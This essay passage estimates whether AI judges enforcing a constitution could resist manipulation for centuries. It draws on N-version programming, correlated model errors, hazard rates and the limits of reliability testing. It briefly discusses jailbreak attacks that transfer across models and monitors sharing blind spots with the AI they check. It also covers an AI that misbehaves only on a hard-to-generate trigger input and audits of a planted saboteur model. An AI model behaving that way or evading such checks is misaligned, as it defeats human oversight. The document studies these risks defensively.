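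A common-cause failure occurs when one weakness or event defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once. Let β be the share of a copy's failures that all the copies have in common. The panel fails at least β × 0.2% of the time, however many copies vote. To keep the cumulative risk to 1%, β would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ in the low scenario, 3 × 10⁻¹¹ in the middle one and 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the high one.

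Few real safeguards are likely to be that independent. If β were 1%, even a million copies would fail together once in 50,000 attempts, or once every 50 days in the low scenario. In the repair model with the same β, all the copies would fail together about once a century, whether there were three or three hundred.

The classic evidence comes from software. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system chooses its output by a vote among them. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, instructed not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before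 Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random ones.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if the programs failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places.

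Their data suggest that voting can work well, and they did not conclude that it is useless. No more than eight of the 27 versions failed on the same input, so a majority of all 27 would have been right every time. But a million tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about three in a million. The inputs were also random, and nobody was searching for one that would make 14 versions fail at once.

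Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 23 models in five coding systems to write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more of these versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Among the 158 pairs of programs that came from different coding systems and both had failures, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

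When Ron and colleagues let the programs vote in threes, the average number of failures per million fell from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made, since the worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419. They reasonably regard this as evidence that voting is worth doing. But a threefold improvement would barely narrow a gap of 7 to 14 orders of magnitude.

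Language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Better training may therefore lower each copy's failure rate but raise β, which would cancel part of the benefit of voting.

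Kim and colleagues also used one model to grade others. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An AI that supervises copies of itself is likely to miss mistakes that it would also make.

Models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer models may not be any more independent if errors become more alike as accuracy improves.

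Attacks that transfer from one model to another are more relevant to manipulation than ordinary mistakes, which are only indirect evidence. The Gray Swan benchmark consists of such attacks, which often worked against models from companies other than Anthropic. The typical attack probably transfers less well, since Gray Swan selected the ones that worked widely, but a manipulator facing a panel of judges would also select attacks that work widely. Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker also transferred from earlier Claude models to newer ones, though it did far better against Opus 5 than against Sonnet 5. That difference suggests that a panel of different models would have some advantage over a panel of identical ones.

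No experiment has measured how often a manipulation defeats a whole panel, so this evidence does not give a value for β. But it makes a β below 3 × 10⁻¹¹ very hard to believe for judges that all read the same petition. The founders also could not easily check whether β is that low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability.

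### Different designs and different information

The founders could try to make the judges fail differently. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways components might fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the designs diverse. An institution could likewise build its judges on different principles, train them on different data, and alter any that turned out to share a weakness. It would have to solve the alignment problem separately for each design. It would also have to keep the weaker designs from forming a majority, or manipulators would concentrate on those.

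Judges with different designs would still have to interpret the same constitution. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures in their experiment to an ambiguity in the specification. If a constitution doesn't make clear whether the land under a chapel belongs to the family or to the congregation, every judge faces the same gap, and a clever petitioner will exploit it. The judges would also have the same evidence, so a forged deed good enough to deceive any careful reader would deceive all of them.

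Giving the judges different information could do more to make their errors independent. Suppose that one judge reads the family's petition, another sees only a form with the size and location of the plot, and a third measures the estate from satellite images. Clever wording affects only the judge that reads it, and a forged deed does not change the measurement. The family would have to corrupt each source in a different way, and success with one would hardly help with the next. This is a much better reason to expect independence than having 15 copies of one AI read the same file.

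Keeping a judge from hearing arguments works best for questions of fact. A satellite can show that an estate covers 140 hectares, but not whether the constitution makes an exception for chapels. A judge has to hear the argument to decide that. Otherwise, it can only apply the existing interpretation.

Founders who care only about stability might be content with that. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed. An enforcer could likewise keep its current interpretation unless every judge, including those that had seen only a bare summary, agreed to change it. It would then reject many good arguments along with the bad ones. The rule also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If a manipulator forges reports of an invasion, the judges can't wait until they all agree, because the next reports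 might be real.

Suppose that all this brought β down to one in 10,000, which would be remarkable by the standards of the experiments so far. The panel would then fail about once in five million attempts, 10,000 times less often than a single copy. But that is still about 1,500 times too often to keep the cumulative risk to 1% in the low scenario, and 3.6 million times too often in the middle one. If other safeguards let only one in a million of the panel's failures become lasting, the cumulative risk would be negligible in the low scenario, about 4% in the middle one and nearly 100% in the high one. Even these figures assume that whatever fools the panel is no more likely than usual to fool the other safeguards.

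## When the failure rate rises or falls over the centuries

All these calculations keep the failure rate constant, although the enforcer and its attackers will both change over the centuries. A hazard rate can follow such changes. It is the chance of lasting compromise in a given period, if none has happened before it. With a century as the period and hₖ as the rate in century number k, the chance that the values survive n centuries is:

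survival = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × ... × (1 − hₙ)

While h is small, it nearly equals that century's pN, the expected number of lasting compromises.

The values can last forever only if the hazard rates add up to a finite number. The probability of survival is at most e^(−sum), so it falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single rate reaches 100%, the probability levels off somewhere above zero. Survival may therefore still fall to zero when the hazard rate keeps falling, if the rate falls too slowly.

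| Hazard rate | Sum of all rates | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 | After 10,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every century | unlimited | 90% | 37% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | zero |
| 10%, then half as much each century | 20% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% divided by the number of the century | unlimited | 74% | 59% | 37% | zero |

The constant rate is the safest of the three for the first thousand years, but it leaves almost no chance of survival over a million years. With the halving rate, the chance of survival falls to 82% after four centuries and hardly changes afterwards.

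If the failure rate in each century is 10% divided by the century's number, it falls to 1% in the tenth century and 0.1% in the hundredth. The sum of the rates still grows without limit, but very slowly. The chance of survival drops below 50% after about 53,000 years and below 10% after about 500 billion, long after the Sun has destroyed the Earth. Lock-in therefore doesn't require a finite sum. For a claim about a million years, only the sum over the first 10,000 centuries matters. To keep the cumulative risk to 1% over that time, a constant failure rate would have to be about one in a million per century.

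### The same question about human extinction

Philosophers disagree about whether the risk of human extinction can fall in this way. In *The Precipice*, which the forum post *What is existential security?* quotes at length, Toby Ord discusses existential risks, those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He points out that a constant risk of 1% per century would give humanity only another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the rates would add up to 10%, and humanity would have a 90.46% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. He recommends a strict "risk budget" for the entire future.

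Ord gives two reasons why this might be easier than it sounds. Some measures, such as building institutions to manage risk, also reduce the danger in later centuries, so constant effort could make the rate fall. And the number of new man-made risks may be limited, because technology may reach a ceiling. According to the post, a constant rate could also be good enough if it were tiny and the future finite. One chance in 100 trillion per year, for a trillion years, adds up to a total risk of about 1%.

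David Thorstad is more sceptical. He argues that a high extinction risk can weaken the claim that reducing the risk has overwhelming value, though people often cite high risk to support that claim. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive only four more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add just one more. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the claim holds only if there is a "time of perils", a dangerous period of less than 50 centuries followed by a risk below 1% per century. Thorstad examines three arguments for expecting this and finds them unconvincing.

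A reader's reply to the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that as people get richer and smarter, they will spend more on survival until further safety costs more than it is worth. The reader also objects to treating a risk of one in 10,000 per century as small. The objection is fair, because that rate gives a cumulative risk of 63% over a million years.

One participant in the discussion of *The discount rate is not zero* raises a danger closer to the one an enforcer would face. They doubt that an aligned AI could repel attacks from misaligned AIs 99.9% of the time, and guess that this alone could put the extinction risk at 1–5% per century. At 5%, the chance of survival would be 60% after ten centuries and 0.6% after a hundred. This guess can't be used as an estimate of h, because it covers every kind of attack and concerns extinction rather than lasting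 compromise.

Ord's reasons for optimism apply only partly to manipulation. Unlike an asteroid, a manipulator will respond to a new safeguard by looking for a way round it. People may also keep producing new arguments and forgeries after they have run out of new technologies to invent.

### Why the rate might rise

If the chapel family's petition fails, their great-grandchildren can read why the registry refused it, along with a century of its refusals to other people, and write a better petition.

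They will probably also have much cheaper computers. Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the lower rate, the same budget would buy 60 million times as many automated attempts after a century. If the enforcer stayed the same, the hazard rate would rise from one in a billion in one century to about 6% in the next. Current hardware is approaching physical limits, so the trend can't continue indefinitely. Computation would also become cheaper for the defenders.

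A rising failure rate can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose it starts at one in a million per century and doubles every century. The cumulative risk is only 0.1% after a thousand years, but it reaches 73% after two thousand.

Something similar has happened to RSA, a widely used encryption method that relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. In 2001 RSA Laboratories published a set of such products as a challenge, including one of 896 binary digits, or bits. In February 2020 a team set a public record by factoring an 829-bit number. The work was spread over many machines and would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A commenter on *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) took the slow progress as confirmation that factoring a 1024-bit number would cost many millions of dollars.

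The record then stood for six and a half years. Eric Lu broke it on 3 September 2026 by factoring an 862-bit number (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with Claude (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). He used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs) (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, on GPUs that would otherwise have been idle (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*).

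The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. It estimates that factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring the 896-bit one, or 300 days at Weis's pace. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the work needed to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them.

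The 896-bit number was mathematically as hard to factor in 2026 as in 2001, but the resources needed for an attack fell abruptly. People who chose longer keys are still safe, because by the site's extrapolation a 2048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work to factor. An AI judge has no equivalent of key length that its designers could double.

### When attackers reuse what works

A manipulator who finds a working input will probably reuse or sell it until the institution fixes the flaw it exploits. So the number of distinct attacks matters more than the number of attempts. A million copies of a petition that the registry already blocks add nothing to the risk. If the million daily attempts in the middle scenario were copies of only a thousand different attacks, N would be a thousand times smaller and the tolerable p a thousand times larger. But p would then be the chance that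 an attack leads to lasting compromise in at least one of its uses before it stops working.

That chance depends on how fast the institution reacts. Suppose people discover one new working attack a year, and each successful use has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in lasting compromise, as in the land registry example. If they use each attack 10,000 times before the registry blocks it, there will be a million successful uses in a century and a 63% chance of lasting compromise. If the registry blocks each attack after 100 uses, the chance falls to 1%. Reacting that much sooner therefore helps as much as making working attacks a hundred times rarer. Quick detection is hardest when manipulators keep a good attack secret and use it once, against the central interpreters.

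### Why the rate might fall

Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to adapt after each mistake it notices, making similar mistakes less likely. They think a serious attempt to destabilise it would probably take many visibly dangerous steps, each of which gives a loyal AI a chance to intervene. A dominant institution could also spend far more on defence than anyone else could spend on attack.

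Invention may also end. Finnveden and colleagues point out that new technologies have often changed a society's values, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. That source of change would end once a civilisation had invented every major technology, a condition they call technological maturity. Attackers would then get no new tools, though they could still find new uses for old ones.

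A forecaster's estimate of the failure rate can fall over time even if no enforcer improves. Suppose half of all possible enforcers have a 10% chance of failing each century, the other half have a 0.1% chance, and the forecaster can't tell which kind a society has. The average failure rate in the first century is about 5%. After 50 centuries, almost all the weak enforcers have failed, so the average for the survivors is about 0.15%. This later drop doesn't reduce the risk the founders face, because they still have an even chance of having built a weak enforcer.

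### The race to find flaws

The institution's best chance of lowering the failure rate is to find flaws before outsiders do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems could test copies of themselves to learn where they fail, starting with tests that take few resources and moving to more demanding ones when there is reason for suspicion. Suppose the defenders make M attempts for every attempt by outsiders, both search in the same way, and the defenders immediately repair whatever they find. Every attempt is then equally likely to be the first to hit a given flaw, so the defenders find it first with probability M/(M + 1).

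If the defenders run 999 tests for every outside attempt, they find all but one flaw in a thousand before attackers do. But they have to be first to find every flaw that could lead to lasting compromise. If there are F such flaws and the outcome for each is independent, the probability that they find them all first is (M/(M + 1))^F, where M is the number of tests per outside attempt.

| Number of flaws (F) | M = 99 | M = 999 | M = 99,999 |
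|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 90% |

To keep the risk to 1%, the defenders need roughly 100 tests per outside attempt for each flaw. In the middle scenario, they would need to run about a billion tests a day for an enforcer with ten flaws, and about a trillion a day for one with 10,000.

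Neither p nor N appears in the formula. A rarer flaw takes attackers longer to find, but it also takes defenders longer, so the odds of winning are the same. Over a limited period, the defenders do a little better than the table suggests, because the rarest flaws may go undiscovered. If the stock of flaws is fixed, the expected number of lost races is F/(M + 1) however long the contest lasts. A hazard rate could therefore have a finite sum without exceptional effort in every century.

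Repairs can undermine this by creating new flaws. If every two repairs introduce one new flaw on average, an initial 100 flaws become 200 in total (100 + 50 + 25 and so on). With M at 999, the chance of winning every race then falls from 90% to about 82%. If every ten repairs introduce nine new flaws, the total is 1,000 and the chance is about 37%. If each repair creates at least one new flaw on average, the flaws may never run out.

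New versions of the AI have a similar effect. Suppose they add 100 flaws per century, all of which somebody finds within that century. With M at 999, the hazard rate is about 10%, and it stays there unless something else changes. If the defenders double their advantage every century, the rate halves each time and the chance of survival levels off at about 81%. If they instead add another thousand tests per outside attempt each century, the rate is 10% divided by the number of the century, and the chance of survival slowly approaches zero. But the defenders can't keep doubling their advantage for long, because within three thousand years they would need a billion times what they started with. They would do better to add fewer flaws in each version.

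The assumption that both sides search alike could be wrong in either direction. The defenders can examine the AI's internal activity and test in private, which should help them. But if the testers are copies of the AI they test, they may share its blind spots. Suppose each flaw has a 1% chance of being one the testers can never recognise. With 100 flaws, there is a 63% chance that they will be unable to recognise at least one, and outsiders will eventually find it however large M is.

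There are also inputs that testers cannot produce. Finnveden and colleagues discuss an AI that behaves well except when it sees something easy to recognise but hard to generate, such as the prime factors of a very large number, so ordinary testing would never reveal the problem. The factors of the 896-bit challenge number would have been such an input before September 2026, but now anybody can look them up. Very long inputs, built up over years, pose a similar problem because they are hard to simulate. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise the AI whenever it meets an input it recognises as unprecedented, or inspect its internal workings for signs of a hidden plan.

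### Freezing the system or updating it

Every repair changes the enforcer, so the founders have to decide how much change to allow. If they freeze it completely, no update can introduce a flaw or quietly alter its values, but its existing flaws will remain, and the founders will be relying on no one ever reaching them. Attackers will have the same target for centuries. A stolen copy never goes out of date, so anyone who has one can keep improving an attack on it indefinitely. If an attack succeeds, the institution can filter out that input, but a variation may get past the filter.

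An enforcer with fixed values may also fit its society less well over time. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that aims to keep power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology leads those people to want a different government, the institution has to give up one of these aims. A manipulator could have considerable influence over which one it gives up.

Updates let the institution fix flaws and make old attacks obsolete, but each update is another opportunity for failure. If one update in a thousand lets through a lasting change to the values, yearly updates produce a 9.5% chance of such a change per century from this source alone. One update per century would reduce that chance to 0.1%, but known flaws might go unfixed for decades.

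More capable versions are particularly hard to check. Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers who are at least as capable as the AI they test can notice any clue it could use to recognize the test. An institution that never improved its AI would keep this advantage. An institution that wanted improvements could make each new version only slightly more capable than its testers, and give several testers more computing power to check each of the new version's decisions. This might catch sudden changes, but a small misreading that one generation of testers accepts could become part of the standard for the next.

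Halting technological progress as well as freezing the AI would deny attackers new tools, but it would not make the hazard rate fall. Cumulative risk is lowest if the institution freezes everything except repairs and the repairs rarely create new flaws, because the number of flaws is then limited and the defenders can gradually fix them.

Cryptographers have chosen to update their methods. *Is RSA broken?* reports that NIST will deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035 in systems under its standards, although nobody has publicly broken a 2048-bit key. The main replacements depend on lattice problems, which come from a different branch of mathematics. A panel of 21 cryptographers that assesses reported breaks has already published a statement on Anthropic's findings about lattice cryptography. Replacing an old method before it fails is sensible, but people have had less time to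 look for weaknesses in the new one.

In one respect, updating should work better for an enforcer than for encryption. Eisele points out that someone can save an encrypted file today and read it years later if they obtain the key. A petition that would have fooled a retired AI judge is useless once every copy of that judge is out of service. But in MacAskill's scenario, the regime keeps the original AI and periodically reloads it to check its successors. If the original can overrule them, a manipulator who can present a persuasive case to it can use an attack that people have been refining since it was built.

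## Whether the required robustness could be shown in advance

Before giving an enforcer control of the courts and the army, the founders would want evidence that its failure rate was low enough. The obvious test is to attack it many times and count the failures.

### Tests without a failure

The best result a tester can hope for is no failures at all. If attempts are independent, the chance that the AI withstands n of them is about e^(−pn). The larger p is, the less likely a perfect score becomes. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 0.05 gives pn = −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, so the 95% upper bound is:

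largest plausible p ≈ 3/n

Opus 5 had zero failures in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% per scenario. If the rate were any higher, Opus 5 would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. The true rate may be much lower, but 129 scenarios are too few to show it.

To keep the cumulative risk to 1%, p can be at most about 0.01/N. For 3/n to be that small, n has to be about 300 times N, so the founders would have to test the AI about 300 times for every attempt it will ever face. In the middle scenario that comes to about 5 × 10¹³ tests, all without a failure. At a million a day, the rate at which people attack the AI in that scenario, the tests would take 150,000 years.

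To be likely to pass, the AI would also have to be more robust than the founders need. An AI that only just met the requirement would fail about three times on average in a test this long, and would have only a 5% chance of no failures. For a 95% chance, its p would have to be about 58 times lower than the requirement. The testers could still accept an AI that failed once, but the failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 470 tests per expected attempt instead of 300.

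If each test cost a tenth of a cent, testing would cost $22 million in the low scenario and $54 billion in the middle one, which a large state could afford. The high scenario would cost about $110 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. But a test this cheap would probably consist of giving one copy a petition and checking the answer, which measures only local failure. To measure lasting compromise, the testers would have to simulate the case notes, the central interpreters and perhaps years of decisions.

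Testers could try to reduce the number of trials by testing the two stages separately. In the middle scenario, the probability p that an attempt causes lasting compromise must be below 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. That limit would be met if at most 5.5 attempts in 100 million caused a local failure and at most one local failure in a million became lasting. About 55 million attempts without a local failure would support the first rate, and three million simulated local failures without a lasting compromise would support the second. The total is nearly a million times smaller than the 5 × 10¹³ trials needed to test both stages together. However, multiplying the two rates assumes that the stages fail independently, which the evidence on common-cause failure makes hard to believe.

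### Lessons from aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

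*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates what it would take to demonstrate reliability of this order, starting from the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n. Its example is a flight computer with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so a test of a single unit would take 1.1 million years, on average, to produce one. With 10,000 units it would take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten. If the computer handles ten inputs a second, p can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which lies between the 1% requirements for the middle and high scenarios.

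Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used records of a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, and the only way they see to rule that out is another long run without failures. An institution that updated its enforcer every year would have to restart much of its testing each time.

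Butler and Finelli did find that testing can cover a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A system with one input a day and a test time of a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years of testing. This didn't help them, because a flight computer receives about ten inputs a second or more. But the founders of an institution can choose how often its most important parts make decisions. If only the central interpreters could change what the system enforces, and they heard one question a day for 500 years, N would be about 183,000, and the founders would need 54 million test questions. If each took an hour, 10,000 copies could answer them all in under eight months.

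That is a good argument for giving the interpreters very little to do. It doesn't establish that their robustness could be shown in advance, because each question would come with a history of petitions, precedents and reports, and the test questions would have to be just as likely to mislead them.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject and found their basic message still valid. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the results could still be doubted because the testing equipment or the "oracle", the procedure that decides if an answer is correct, might be untrustworthy. An enforcer's oracle would have to judge trillions of readings of the constitution. No group of people could do that, so another AI would have to, and it might accept the same bad arguments as the AI being tested.

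Regulators have mostly accepted that they cannot verify the reliability they require. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation rules of 1990 required a very low failure probability but accepted a weaker form of certification because nobody could prove that the requirement was met. Founders in a hurry might likewise accept weaker evidence that their AI would resist manipulation.

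### Confidence from before the tests

Testers rarely start from complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini show how much difference this makes by first taking the case of someone who does. If such a person has watched a system run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t is:

chance of survival = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

By this formula, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting that long again. If we count attempts instead of hours, a 99% chance of withstanding N attempts requires 99N tests without a failure. That is about a third of what the 3/n rule gives, but still a very large number. The formula also limits what an enforcer's own history could show. An enforcer that had kept its values for 500 years would have an even chance of keeping them for another 500, but a 99% chance of keeping them for just the next five years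 or so.

To do better, the founders need good reasons for confidence before the tests begin. Engineers often rely on the record of similar products. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes, and nobody will have that many earlier societies to compare.

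Extremely reliable software exists. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by using them for years.

Careful design can still provide a different kind of evidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, good practice in building software is evidence for its "probability of perfection", the chance that it has no faults at all, but much weaker evidence about whether p is below a particular level. For an enforcer, perfection would mean having no reachable weakness.

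Suppose an engineer is 96% sure that her enforcer has no reachable weakness, and it then passes N tests, one for each attempt it will face in use. The remaining risk is about 1% at most, whatever the value of p. The tests would almost certainly have revealed a weakness with a large p, and one with a tiny p would probably never matter. The risk is highest for a weakness in between, with an even chance of escaping the tests and then an even chance of causing a lasting compromise, which gives 4% × ½ × ½, or 1%. With ten times as many tests, she would need to be only about 76% sure beforehand for the same risk.

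Prior confidence can therefore replace most of the 300N tests. But the engineer in the earlier example was only 20% sure, and even that looked optimistic for an AI that reads free text.

### Forecasting rare failures

Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a small test. They can measure how close the model came to failing, not only whether it failed.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes its forecasts using the elicitation probability of an input, which is the chance that the model responds to it in the forbidden way. A model may refuse a harmful request every time a tester tries it and still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying. For some behaviours, testers don't need to repeat the request. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and testers can use these probabilities to calculate the chance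 of a specific answer.

Most of the danger comes from the few inputs with the highest elicitation probabilities, and larger collections of inputs contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each probability P to a score, −ln(−ln P). Under extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as the highest flood in a century, the top scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of inputs. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, so a test of 1,000 inputs might forecast the worst of 100,000.

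Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 inputs to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts for the single most dangerous input were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the remaining errors must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is more dangerous than being too high.

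Errors of this size would matter a lot for an enforcer. If the founders forecast a cumulative risk of 1% but the expected number of compromises is ten times higher than they assumed, the risk is 10%. If it is fifty times higher, the risk is 39%.

Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude. If the method worked equally well at the scale of the middle scenario, the founders would need about 180 million test inputs instead of 5 × 10¹³. Starting from a thousand inputs, they would have to extrapolate across eight orders of magnitude, and a curve that fits a small test can be badly wrong further out. Jones and colleagues are fairly optimistic about longer forecasts, but they acknowledge that they drew the test inputs and the later inputs from the same source, and that real adversaries may adapt.

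Later work has concentrated on measuring very small probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers so that they come up often, then corrects for the steering. If steering makes an answer a million times more likely, each appearance counts as only a millionth. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator, whose results could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Both reduce the computation needed to learn how dangerous a given input is, but they don't help the founders much if nobody will think of writing the dangerous petition for 200 years.

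### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally. If it could reveal weaknesses directly, testers would not have to guess which inputs exploit them.

A clean inspection is stronger evidence of robustness when the tools can detect a larger share of weaknesses. If the engineer who is 20% sure that her enforcer has no reachable weakness uses tools that can detect 99% of weaknesses, and they find none, her confidence should rise to 96%. N successful tests would then bring the risk down to about 1%. If the tools can detect only half of weaknesses and find none, her confidence should rise to 33%.

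An inspector would have trouble finding out how reliable her tools are. Developers can plant flaws on purpose and see whether inspectors catch them. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes one such test, in which the company's audits caught a model trained to sabotage the company openly. But a planted saboteur may be much easier to catch than a weakness that nobody put there. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but thinks a failure to find any is little evidence that there is none.

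Some leading researchers have also scaled back their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues reported turning from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving narrower safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for these tools is growing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

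Vulnerability to manipulation may be especially hard to detect. A secret plan gives an inspector something to find in a model, but a judge that would fall for a particular argument about chapels may contain nothing unusual until somebody presents the argument, and it then sincerely believes the conclusion. Monitors might notice the change as it happened, which would help with repair but wouldn't provide a guarantee in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness of many monitoring techniques is still poorly understood.

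### Formal proof

A mathematical proof covers every possible input. If engineers prove that something cannot happen, the number of attempts no longer matters.

Formal verification would suit parts of an enforcer well. Engineers might prove that no program can alter the stored constitution without valid signatures, that a clerk can only approve, refuse or refer a case, and that nothing in the case notes reaches the interpreters without review. These are properties of ordinary software, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models are making it feasible to formally verify such software at a much larger scale.

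Robustness is harder to prove for a neural network. Proofs about networks typically concern small changes to one input, showing, for example, that a network will label a photograph the same way as long as no pixel changes by more than a certain amount. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a petition while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The founders also need a guarantee about all petitions, including ones that resemble nothing in the tests.

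The founders would first have to define manipulation precisely enough for a proof. They could count the AI as manipulated whenever its verdict differs from the one the constitution requires, but a proof would then need a formula for the required verdict in every case. The founders want an AI judge because they can't write that formula.

Narrower definitions of robustness are more promising. For example, the founders could require that the AI's verdict never depend on the order in which it hears the arguments. Engineers could guarantee this without proving anything about the network, by having a simple program sort the arguments into a standard order first. Manipulators could then no longer influence the verdict by reordering arguments, though a bad argument could still persuade the AI.

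Proofs can fail too. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a proof may contain an error, or it may rest on a formal description of the system and its surroundings that doesn't match reality. They considered the second problem more fundamental because better tools can catch errors in a proof but can't show that the engineers described the world correctly. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

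Proof could rule out many of the ways a local failure becomes lasting and make the rest easier to test. The family with the chapel could not change the text or set a precedent without review, so they would have to convince the interpreters openly.

### When tests differ from real use

The 3/n rule applies only to attempts like those in the test. Suppose that one future attempt in a million uses a method that no tester thought of, and that this method works half the time. In the middle scenario, manipulators would succeed about 91,000 times, even if the founders had run 5 × 10¹³ tests without a failure, because none of those tests would have used the method.

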